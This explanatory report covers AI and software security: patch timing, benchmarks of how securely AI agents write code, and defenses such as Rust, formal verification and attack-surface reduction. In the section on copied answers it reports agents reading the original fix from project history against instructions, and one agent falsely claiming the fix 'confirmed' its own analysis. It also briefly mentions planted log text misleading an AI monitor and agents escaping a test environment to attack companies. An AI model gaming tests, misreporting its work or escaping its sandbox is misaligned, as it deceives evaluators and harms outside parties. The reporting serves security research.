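| Expected cost of waiting a day | $10,000 | $100 |
| Expected saving from a day of testing | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Better choice | Install immediately | Test first |

With these invented figures, testing stops being worthwhile once the daily chance of a break-in passes 0.2%. AI can strengthen the case for either choice. Faster attacks make waiting riskier, while more patches make outages more likely and leave less time to test each one. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* that former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause downtime if people aren't careful.

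CISA's catalogue lists flaws that attackers already use, which helps administrators decide which patches are urgent. But waiting for a listing is risky on exposed machines, because by then somebody has already been attacked and the next victim may have only hours to install the patch. On internal machines, a listing is a sensible reason to stop testing and install the patch.

The hospital's main remaining option for the scanner is to isolate it on a separate network that accepts connections from only two or three computers. An attacker then has to break into one of those first. But doctors can no longer open scans from every desk, and a harmful picture can still get in if staff load outside pictures into the scanner. Government guidance recommends isolating systems that can't receive updates, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how well it works. The same is true of giving each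 user and program only the access it needs. Building software in sealed compartments can also limit the damage from an attack, but a hospital can't add compartments to a scanner it has already bought.

Organizations can also watch for attacks on machines they haven't patched yet. AI could help because it can read far more warnings than a person can. One vendor reports that 80% of its system's alerts were correct over 120 days of real use. But in one test, an AI system that sorted alerts missed at least 40.4% of those that came from an attack. In another, text planted in a log misled the model. AI monitoring is therefore useful alongside patching, but for now it isn't reliable enough to justify delaying a patch.

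An organization also needs to measure how long its own updates take, as Lbath and colleagues advise. The average can be misleading here too. If a company updates 95 of its 100 servers in two days and forgets the other five for a year, the average delay is about 20 days, which isn't close to the actual delay for any server. A list of the machines that still lack the patch would be more useful, since those are the ones an attacker can exploit.

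## Writing new code without new flaws

New features can add flaws to software even as patching removes old ones. AI writes about half of the new code in teams that have adopted coding assistants, according to Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). An agent that can spot a missing length check in someone else's code might still omit one from the code it writes.

Skill at finding flaws hasn't so far been enough for models to write secure code. In June, Compagna (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for Endor Labs, which sells software security tools. The model's code worked on 59.8% of 200 coding tasks, but it both worked and avoided a known flaw on only 19.0%. Unlike a search for flaws, a request to write a feature doesn't make security the goal, so the model has to account for security unprompted.

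### Scanners, attacks and expert readers

Researchers check new code in three main ways. They run a scanner over it, attack the running program in an exploit test, or have an expert read the code and work out what could go wrong.

Scanners miss any flaw their rules don't describe, so studies that rely on them can understate how common flaws are in AI-written code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek et al., 2026) describes a case in which a scanner found the weakness researchers were looking for in 18% of an AI assistant's programs, while people found it in 74%.

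Exploit tests also miss some flaws, though they can catch many that scanners overlook. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 237 working programs. Its attacks broke 64 programs that a leading commercial scanner had passed. The scanner flagged 25 that the attacks hadn't broken, and 7 of those warnings were correct.

An expert can catch flaws that no rule or test anticipates. But expert review takes a lot of labor and is hard to repeat for each new model, as *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes.

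Because an empty program would pass all these checks, the better studies count a program as secure only if it also works.

### Complete web applications in 2025

Vero and colleagues built a benchmark of 392 tasks in which models write complete web backends, the parts of websites that run on the server. The tasks combine 28 kinds of backend with 14 programming frameworks. OpenAI's o1 wrote the most working programs, succeeding on 62% of tasks. Attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs, and no model wrote programs that were both working and secure for more than 37% of tasks.

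One task was a web calculator. The shortest solution runs the visitor's formula as code, which gives the right answer but would also run any other code the visitor typed. Safe calculators were about 15% longer than unsafe ones, and the average difference across all tasks was 5%. Security therefore required little extra code, but the model had to account for visitors typing something other than a formula.

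### Veracode's flat average

Since its first report, Veracode has run the same 80 tasks, each of which asks a model to fill in part of a single function. In summer 2026, 11 new models avoided the flaw in 56% of cases on average, compared with 55% in the first report. GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, below the 72% that an earlier model, GPT-5 Mini, had reached. On 80 tasks, the two models' scores differ by about three answers, so the apparent decline may be due to chance.

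The average has stayed flat partly because of the four types of flaw that Veracode chose. Across all the models it has tested, the results are:

| Type of flaw | Tasks without the flaw |
|---|---|
| Weak encryption | 87% |
| Text from a visitor changes a database query | 83% |
| Text from a visitor runs as code in a web page | 15% |
| Text from a visitor forges entries in a log | 12% |

If models never made the first two mistakes, the average across the four types would rise by less than 8 points, so a large improvement has to come from the last two. For those, the right choice depends on where the text came from. A single function often doesn't show that, so failures on these tasks are partly due to missing information.

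Veracode also uses its own scanner, checks only that the code compiles, and tests models without the tools an agent has. It sells products for securing code, so it benefits when its results alarm readers. The flat average is still useful evidence that better general ability doesn't fix every type of flaw.

Santos de Moura and colleagues used exploit tests and found more progress. They ran 32 models from seven families on 119 short tasks, 100 times each. In every family, the newest generation wrote code that both worked and was secure more often than the oldest did, though none closed the gap between working and secure code. Some of the newest commercial models also made memory and arithmetic mistakes that their predecessors had avoided.

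### Adding features to real projects

Most programmers add to existing software, and that work is harder to imitate in a test. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the SusVibes benchmark in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* from past security fixes in open-source Python projects. For each fix, they took the version before it, removed the feature that contained the flaw and had an AI agent write a request for that feature. The agent under test must then rebuild the feature. The project's own tests show whether it works, and hidden tests from the original fix show whether the flaw is back.

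One task concerns the password check in Django, a framework for building websites. An agent's version returned immediately if an account had no usable password. It worked, but an attacker could have learned from the response times which usernames existed.

The agent that most often wrote working code used Claude Sonnet 4. It solved 61% of the 200 tasks, but its code was both working and secure on only 10.5% of them. On a revised set of 186 tasks that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented under the same title, the same agent's figures were 57% and 11.8%.

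Endor Labs has since run the benchmark on newer agents. In April, *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) concluded that agents were "not getting better at writing safe code". The table gives Endor Labs' own results from February to September 2026, including its later corrections to every row but the first. Cursor, Claude Code and Codex are tools that let a model work as a coding agent.

| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
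|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

April's conclusion no longer holds, because the best agents now write secure code about three times as often as the best agent in the original paper. Small differences between rows mean little, since Endor Labs puts the uncertainty at 2 to 3 points or more. The tool can matter as much as the model. Endor Labs found that Fable 5 reached 29% in Cursor but 19% in Claude Code.

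Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, notes that the two September models had nearly the same secure share despite coming from different companies, and suggests that the difficulty lies more in the problem than in either model. But the share was about 30% for the companies' previous models, so it is not fixed. Models trained on much the same public code could also share weaknesses.

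### Agents that copied the answer

Some agents did well on SusVibes because they found the original fix in the project's full history, which came with each project. The agents had instructions not to look there for the answer, but in Compagna's April tests, SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 looked there for the answer anyway in 163 of 200 tasks.

*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, June 2026) described two less obvious ways of copying. One agent read a repaired copy of the program among the installed files and wrote that it "confirms" the agent's own analysis, although its earlier notes contained no such analysis. It then reproduced the copy character for character. Other models seemed to remember fixes from training, and repeated long comments or catalogue numbers that appeared nowhere in the task. Remembered fixes made up 137 of the 182 confirmed cases.

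Endor Labs now counts copied and remembered answers as failures. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), this change lowers Opus 5's secure rate from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%, which puts Fable 5.1 ahead. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the same checks confirmed no copying. The adjusted rates may be too low, because a model that remembered a fix might have solved the task without it. Opus 5's ability on unfamiliar code probably lies between its two scores.

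### The hardest current test

The lowest recent scores come from LSCBench, published in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026). The benchmark turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into three tasks: writing the missing function, the whole file, or a large part of the project. The instructions never mention security, and hidden attacks test the resulting code.

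Six leading agents wrote working code in 74 to 91% of tasks, but secure code in only 16 to 25%. Claude Fable 5, which did best, avoided the flaw in all three versions of the task for only 12% of the vulnerabilities, so success in one version was weak evidence of success in the others.

In one task, Kimi K3 had to write code that imports files uploaded by users. It chose a file reader whose default setting lets an uploaded file create any kind of object inside the program. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, fixed a bug they revealed and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but it failed all four security tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe setting of the same reader.

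Wu and colleagues favored vulnerabilities with complicated fixes in large projects, which helps explain the low scores. Many of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max model helped write the tasks and was also tested on them, though it ranked in the middle. Results were much better on the 48 tasks in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), where Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote working, secure code 86.7% of the time.

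### What the failure rates leave out

Every LSCBench task comes from a place where someone has already made a serious mistake, so a secure rate of 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Much ordinary code, such as a change to a button's color, offers far fewer chances to make such a mistake. In a study that Santos de Moura and colleagues cite, GPT-4 wrote 2,500 websites, and at least 11% of them had exploitable flaws.

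The tests also can't show whether AI writes less secure code than people do. In SusVibes, a human programmer wrote the flawed version of every feature, so people would score zero on the benchmark's own measure. That score would be unfair to people, as the headlines are to AI. A fair comparison would use tasks chosen without knowing who had failed them, and would give programmers and agents the same instructions and tests. None of these benchmarks includes such a comparison.

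Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which programmers who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it. That is a reason to worry about how people check AI's work, but the experiment is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026 because it predates them. They also cite studies that found flawed AI-written code in public projects, so the problem isn't limited to benchmarks. To show that AI has made software worse, researchers would need to compare AI-written code with code that people wrote for similar purposes.

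### Knowing the defense and leaving it out

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on Ilya Kabanov's study of four leading models, conducted with funding from the security company Checkmarx. In several cases, a model named the right defense in its planning notes and then wrote code without it.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common this is. Before writing any code, their agent chose the most relevant weaknesses from a list. Even when its working code was insecure, it had chosen the right weakness about 61% of the time, compared with 74% when the code was secure. Some of the correct choices may have been lucky, since the agent chose seven or eight weaknesses per task.

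One explanation is that the prompts did not ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues tested this on LSCBench by adding a sentence that asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Secure without the sentence | Secure with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the sentence raised the secure rate by 16 to 22 points and barely affected whether the code worked. The models stayed the same, so this part of the gap is not a fixed limit of the models. But even in the best result, more than half of the tasks did not end with code that was both working and secure.

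Security reminders have helped less elsewhere. They added 1 to 8 points in Kabanov's tests on real projects. On the 48 tasks that had been easy for Sonnet 5.5, asking for security raised the secure rate by only about one point, because some of the safer programs no longer worked. SusVibes already includes a reminder, so its low scores can't be due to the lack of one.

More specific warnings can also backfire. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share of working programs fell from 61% to 56%, and the secure share stayed at 10.5%. The agent avoided some flaws but broke programs that had been working and secure. Newer models may cope better with such warnings.

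Another explanation is that developers train models mainly to write working code. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) argues that secure and insecure code often give the same results on ordinary inputs, so functional tests can't reward the secure version. Past scores only partly fit this explanation. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro wrote working code more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro when both used Claude Code, but its secure rate stayed at 4.5%. GPT-6 Astra, however, gained about 14 points on both measures over GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiments that rewarded security during training are better evidence, because they did improve the code.

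Models also learn from old, flawed code. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues read 120 failed attempts and found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. This may be why agents did no worse on security, and sometimes better, when they rebuilt a large part of a project than when they filled in one function, where the surrounding code makes them more likely to repeat the original design.

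The task may also leave out information that the agent needs. On LSCBench, agents wrote working code without memory errors in 34% of the relevant tasks. Programmers can usually tell from nearby code that they need a length check to prevent such an error. The agents succeeded in less than 1% of tasks where the code could reveal private information, and in 2% of tasks where a user could make the server contact a forbidden address. The instructions didn't say which data was private or which addresses were forbidden, and a general security reminder hardly helped with these flaws.

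Sometimes the agent can find the missing information in the project. One SusVibes task involved the error log of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. Fable 5.1 read how the project checks logins and noticed that the obvious way to serve the log would skip that check. It was the only agent in Endor Labs' tests to solve the task securely.

Missing information can't explain every failure, because agents still failed about two-thirds of the tasks about memory errors. Kimi K3 also had the information that its files came from users, but it didn't use the safe setting that was available.

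### Self-review and a second reviewer

Asking a model to think longer or check its own work has given mixed results. In Kabanov's study, more reasoning didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. On LSCBench, Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and still had the highest secure rate.

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study for the security consultancy IOActive, compared six levels of security instructions and scored the resulting code with automatic detectors. Adding examples of safe and unsafe code raised scores by about 1.5 points on average, but that gain disappeared when the model also had to review and correct its own output. Anthropic's models improved with self-review, while OpenAI's lost most of the gain from the examples. The detectors may not have registered some improvements, since they have the same limits as other scanners.

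SecGent, a more structured system built around self-evaluation, outperformed Claude Code with a security prompt on the 48 tasks from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*. It raised Sonnet 5.5's secure rate to 93.3%, compared with 87.9% for Claude Code, and kept more of the programs working.

Kabanov got his best results by separating the work into stages. Before writing code, the model listed who might attack the feature and how (a threat model). This raised the share of working, secure code from 24–36% to 43–49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. The extra stages used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone, which may be worthwhile for a login page but wasteful for a change of color.

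A different model may be a better reviewer than the one that wrote the code, because models make different mistakes. In 44% of LSCBench tasks, at least one of the six agents wrote working, secure code, compared with 25% for the best single agent. A team that picked among the agents' answers would reach 44% only if it ran all six and always recognized the secure one. But a reviewer can notice a flaw it would have made itself, so review could in principle do better than 44%. Wu and colleagues recommend a second reviewing model but didn't test one.

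These experiments partly show whether AI that finds flaws also avoids making them. A model doesn't reliably use its knowledge of flaws while writing code, but a team can use that knowledge by having the model review code as a separate task.

### More code at the same flaw rate

AI can add flaws to software even if its code is as safe as human code. Suppose a company writes 100 features a month, two of which contain a serious flaw. Its reviewers can read 100 features a month, and they catch half the flaws in what they read, so one flawed feature is released. If AI triples the number of features and the company hires no more reviewers, about five flawed features are released each month.

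| | Features | Flaws written | Flaws released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| With AI, same flaw rate | 300 | 6 | 5 |
| With AI, half the flaw rate | 300 | 3 | 2.5 |
| With AI, half the flaw rate, and an AI reviewer that catches half the flaws before people review 100 features | 300 | 3 | 1.25 |

In the second row, three times as much code leads to five times as many released flaws, because two-thirds of the features now reach users without a review. In the last row, each feature is less than half as likely as before AI to reach users with a flaw, but the company still releases slightly more flaws. Customers may accept that in exchange for three times as many features, but attackers still have more flaws to choose from.

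Haynes estimates that human review of Fable 5.1's run on SusVibes would cost $7,800. The model produced 156 working changes for $672, and 67 of them were secure, but a person would have to read all 156 to find out which. The estimate assumes half an hour per change at $100 an hour.

Better models raise the total cost of review, as Haynes concludes, but under the same assumptions they slightly lower the cost of each secure change, which is about $126 with Fable 5.1 and $133 with Opus 5. Reviewers also spend a larger share of their time on code worth keeping, if half an hour is long enough to recognize a flaw that every test missed.

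### A procedure for accepting AI-written code

Nobody has tested the procedure below as a whole, but most of its steps follow from the experiments. Suppose the maintainer of the image library wants an AI agent to add a feature that loads captions from a web address.

1. Before the agent writes anything, she has it draft a threat model and corrects the draft herself. It should say which inputs may come from strangers, which data must stay private and which addresses the library may contact. Only she may know some of these answers.
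2. She includes those rules in the request, asks for secure code and points the agent to functions that already do the job safely, such as one that checks lengths before copying. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend this because models tend to follow the examples in front of them.
3. She runs the project's normal tests from a copy that the agent can't change, since a security request can break a feature.
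4. A different model turns each rule into an attack and runs it against the new code. One test might use an address on the owner's private network, which the library should refuse to contact.
5. She runs a scanner too, but treats a clean result as weak evidence.
6. Another model, in a fresh session, reviews the change and has to demonstrate any flaw it reports. Otherwise she could spend her day on false alarms.
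7. She reads the parts that handle outside files, web addresses, passwords or permissions. If the change is too large for her to understand, she sends it back and asks for smaller ones.

If a change touches none of those things, the normal tests, a scan and a quick look are probably enough. After switching to a new model, she should repeat the attacks she used to test earlier features, because an upgrade can bring back old mistakes.

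She should also record which changes AI wrote and which flaws people later find in them. After a year or two, she could compare the AI-written changes with similar ones written by people. She would learn more about her own project from that comparison than from a benchmark.

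## Removing whole classes of flaws

Even with a careful procedure for new code, the image library is safe only if somebody notices every missing length check. Its maintainer could instead choose a design in which a missing check does little or no harm. She can use a language that prevents memory errors, prove that the library never crashes, remove code that nobody needs, or isolate the library from the rest of the phone. These methods also work on flaws that nobody has found yet.

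### Memory-safe languages

The image library is written in C, a language that lets a program write outside the memory it has set aside. If the library copies a 70-character caption into a space for 64, the last six characters overwrite whatever comes next, which can let an attacker change what the program does. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, each space carries its own length, and ordinary code can't write past the end. The long caption might crash the photo app, but the attacker gets nothing else.

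Rust's compiler also prevents a program from using a piece of memory after giving it back. Each piece has one owner in the code, and the compiler rejects any program that might use the memory after the owner is done with it. It rejects some harmless programs too, which is how it avoids the limit in Rice's theorem. Java and Kotlin prevent the same errors by tracking memory while the program runs, but this extra work makes them less suitable for the lowest layers of an operating system.

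Memory errors deserve this attention because, as the security company ThreatDown explains, they are usually more severe than other flaws and attackers are more likely to use them. But Rust can't stop a program from showing one customer another customer's invoices, because a program can do that while using its memory correctly.

Rust code that controls hardware or calls a C library sometimes has to do things the compiler can't check, and programmers mark those parts as "unsafe". About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). One of them nearly caused Android's first memory vulnerability in Rust, an overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF, but Google caught it before any public release. Android also surrounds large blocks of memory with zones that programs can't access, so the overflow would have caused only a crash.

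That was the only memory flaw Google had found in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million. One flaw is too few to give a precise rate, and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer code. But even if the Rust code contains 20 more, the rate would be about 4 per million, less than 1/200 of the rate for C and C++.

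### Why Android could leave its old code alone

Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), the number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024, so the smaller share was not merely the result of an increase in other flaws.

Google achieved this mainly by using memory-safe languages for new code. Suppose an operating system contains 800 memory flaws, its developers find and fix a quarter of the remaining ones each year, and new code adds 200 a year, so the total stays at 800. If the developers then write all new code in Rust, they find 200 flaws in the first year, 150 in the second and 47 in the sixth, without rewriting any old code. Android's numbers fell at about this rate, even though its developers kept adding some C++.

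Some old flaws stayed hidden until AI began to find them, so old flaws don't turn up at the steady rate the example assumes. Lbath and colleagues looked at software where the age of the flawed code is known, including Linux and Windows. They found that from July to October 2026, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Android's figures end in 2025, so they can't show how many such flaws its old C code still contains. Writing new code in Rust prevents new memory flaws, but somebody still has to search the old code or replace it.

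Switching to Rust has been less of a burden for Google than one might expect. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that Google rolls back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Developers may have picked Rust for easier jobs, which could skew the comparison, although he compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers. Google also had to pay for training and years of work on tools, which a small project might not be able to afford.

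AI agents could reduce the cost of using Rust by writing the code themselves. The agents tested on LSCBench often made memory errors even when nearby code showed that a check was necessary. Outside unsafe blocks, Rust performs the check automatically, even if the agent omits it.

### Translating old C code with AI

An AI model can translate existing C code into Rust, but getting *safe* Rust is difficult. Older tools translate C line by line and mark nearly everything as unsafe, so the Rust program has the same memory flaws as the original.

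*ENCRUST* (Sim, 2026) describes a two-phase way to avoid this. The AI first rewrites one function at a time in safe Rust and puts it inside a thin wrapper with the same interface as the old C function, so the rest of the program can call it without any changes. An agent then works across the whole program to handle problems that can't be solved within a single function, such as data that many functions change. Its edits must pass an automatic check.

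The usual way to check a translation is to run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Interpreters, which run programs written in another language, suit this method because every existing script can serve as a test. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) covers the translation of such programs. But matching results, however many, can't prove that the two versions always agree. They also shouldn't agree on every input. An overlong caption makes the C library overwrite memory, which the Rust library must not do, so somebody has to decide which differences are improvements.

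The published translations to safe Rust that Lbath and colleagues found were a few thousand lines at most, while curl has about 178,000. The two studies they cite date from 2024 and 2025, so today's agents can probably handle more. Nobody has yet shown that agents can translate a program the size of curl and preserve the behavior its users rely on.

A project doesn't have to translate everything, though. Google replaced the parts of the Chromium browser that read PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format. These parts handle files from strangers, so a flaw there is especially dangerous. The maintainer of the image library could likewise start with the code that reads captions and titles.

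### What a proof of a program contains

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a written specification requires. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written proofs, separates three components. The implementation is the ordinary code. The specification states what must be true for all valid inputs, whereas a test covers one input at a time. The proof shows that the code meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows logically.

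Here is a simplified caption function in Dafny, a language designed for verification:

```
method CopyCaption(caption: string)
    returns (ok: bool, space: string)
  ensures |space| <= 200
  ensures |caption| <= 200 ==> ok && space == caption
{
  if |caption| <= 200 { return true, caption; }
  return false, "";
}
```

The two lines that begin with "ensures" are the specification. The first requires that the result never exceed 200 characters, and the second that the function return every caption of up to 200 characters unchanged. The lines in braces are the implementation. The proof has two cases. If the caption fits, the function returns it, so both requirements hold. If it doesn't fit, the function returns an empty text, so the first requirement holds and the second doesn't apply. Dafny proves this automatically for every possible caption.

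Dafny proves only that the code meets its specification, which can itself be incomplete or wrong. Without the second "ensures" line, a function that rejected every caption would also pass. If the maintainer wrote 64 where the format allows 200, Dafny would accept a function that rejects valid pictures.

Proving real programs correct used to take a great deal of work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The Dafny project (2025) notes that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler.

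AI is well suited to this work because a bad proof does no harm. The checker rejects it and the model tries again, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*. He expected AI to make verification mainstream. Less than a year later, Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this had happened, though he still doesn't feel confident when he hears that someone has verified a system.

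### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest public result so far is in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the verification startup Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. The libraries already had small test programs that feed them arbitrary data. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an automatic process turned these tests into specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof.

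The proofs cover 239 of these test programs, or entry points. Each proof shows that its program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 MB. The maintainer of the image library couldn't test every possible file of even 100 bytes, but a proof like this would cover them all.

The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including an overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. A proof that can't be completed often points to the flaw that prevents it, so verification can find flaws as well as rule them out.

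These guarantees have several limits.

- They don't extend to functions that the entry point never calls.
- A program that exits normally can still give the wrong answer. The earlier patch that put the wrong colors at the edge of a picture could pass a no-crash proof.
- They apply to a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes. Most phones and servers use other processors.

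The last limit is already starting to ease. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof of one complete program for x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers. The proof covers the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Experts guided the AI models, and Zellic has a commercial interest because it sells security reviews, but a proof checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

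### What Fermat's Last Theorem implies for software

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. This makes it hard to argue that programs are too long or intricate for AI to verify. The no-crash proofs are already much longer in total.

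But the theorem was a favorable case. Its statement fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on it for centuries, and Claude had a human proof to follow. There is no comparable statement of what makes a photo app secure, so somebody has to write down which files the app may read and what it may send over the network, and revise that list whenever the app changes.

People now spend their time writing these statements. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project in which the definitions and theorem statements took more human effort than the proofs. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and people had to read every line because no checker can tell whether a definition means what its author intended. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same point in *The proof is in the spec*, written for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind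 of expertise.

AI models also did poorly when researchers asked them to write the code, the specification and the proof together, in a benchmark called VerifyThisBench that Lbath and colleagues cite. The benchmark dates from May 2025, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. The no-crash proofs don't show whether AI can do all three, because Claude started from existing code and tests.

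An attacker can also exploit the unverified code that a verified program relies on. Ten AI agents wrote and verified a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean. kirancodes.me then reported a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified code that runs Lean programs. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study of verified distributed systems, in which most failures occurred where verified code met unverified code.

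Software labeled as verified sometimes has less proved about it than the label suggests. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticizes the company Cryspen over a bug in a low-level part of its verified encryption library that made the library produce wrong results. A week later, Bhargavan replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that the company was revising its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely. Gunton similarly found gaps in the verification of SP1, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly, after its makers had announced a plan to verify all its core components. Buyers should therefore ask which property a company has proved, for which code, and under which assumptions.

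### Removing code that nobody needs

A program's attack surface is the part an attacker can reach. If the image library reads 30 formats and the photo app uses three, a flaw in any of the other 27 can still endanger the phone. The phone maker can build the library without support for those 27. The flaws remain in the public source code, but a harmful picture can no longer reach them on that phone.

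In *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, Rohlf (2026) argues that fixing flaws one at a time scales poorly because repairing even a critical one gives no information about those that remain. Removing access to code also protects against its remaining flaws, including any that attackers are already using.

The benefit of removing code depends on how thoroughly attackers search. Suppose a program has 100,000 lines with 100 flaws spread evenly through them. An attacker with time to read 5,000 lines comes across about five flaws, and would still come across about five if the owner removed half the code. But an attacker with an AI system that reads everything would come across 50 flaws instead of 100. A smaller attack surface therefore matters more when attackers can easily search all the code. The defender also has half as much code to check.

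The best independent evidence comes from kernel tailoring, which builds a copy of the Linux kernel containing only the parts a particular machine needs. In a 2013 study cited by Lbath and colleagues, tailoring removed 50 to 85% of the attack surface. Administrators can tailor a kernel without waiting for its maintainers, but they may remove something the machine rarely needs and not discover the mistake until the machine needs it.

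AI can help by working out which code is reachable and which of it a particular user needs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* that Anthropic tried this on 25 open-source projects, and Claude flagged 493 issues. She quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake as saying, "Attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works." Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* that in 94 cases a project dropped a security control without warning the user, leaving administrators to believe it was still on.

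The most concrete result is in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. With Claude's help, Anthropic removed a fifth of the code that a stranger can reach before logging in. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) adds that the findings led to fixes in OpenSSH. A fifth is modest compared with the kernel results, but this code is some of the most exposed on the internet, and its developers had probably left little to remove.

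### Barriers inside a program

Compartmentalization limits what an attacker gains from a remaining flaw. The phone maker could run the image library in a separate process, a running program with its own memory, and deny that process access to the network and the owner's files. An attacker who took over the process could change how a picture looks but couldn't read the owner's messages without also finding a flaw in the barrier.

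Google's Chrome browser runs pages from different sites in different processes, a design called Site Isolation, so a malicious page that takes over its own process can't simply read the bank page in the next tab. Lbath and colleagues report that the design covers 94 flaws reported from 2014 to 2018 that let one site get at another's data. After Google introduced it, such reports fell from 9 to 2 in six months. These numbers are small, and part of the drop could be chance, but the 94 earlier flaws show that the design addresses a recurring problem.

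Separate processes use more memory, and dividing an existing program is slow because engineers have to decide what each component needs and how it should exchange data with the others. AI agents look well suited to this work, but Lbath and colleagues found no test of agents that draw and enforce such boundaries beyond single components.

The barrier between compartments is also software and can have its own flaws. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside companies in July 2026 had first used an unknown flaw to escape their test environment. A defender who relies on compartments should keep the code that enforces them small, which makes it a good candidate for formal verification.

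### How strong the evidence is

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defenses. Both "strong" and "moderate" grades require a measured result that doesn't come from a vendor alone. For a "strong" grade, the result must show a security benefit in widespread use and be confirmed by a second organization or over several years. For a "moderate" grade, which automatic updates received, a result on real software is enough. All other evidence is graded "weak".

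| Method | Main evidence | Who measured it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Android's fall from 76% to below 20% | Google, over several years | Strong |
| Smaller attack surface | 50 to 85% of the kernel's attack surface removed | Independent researchers | Moderate |
| Compartmentalization | 94 past Chrome flaws covered | Google | Moderate |
| Formal verification with AI | No-crash proofs for 123 libraries | Anthropic | Weak |

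Most of the AI-based defenses on the list are rated "weak", including AI checks of patches and AI systems that watch for intruders. Two are rated "moderate", AI-written patches that people review and scans of a company's own code. Lbath and colleagues conclude that established design practices have better support than most AI-based methods.

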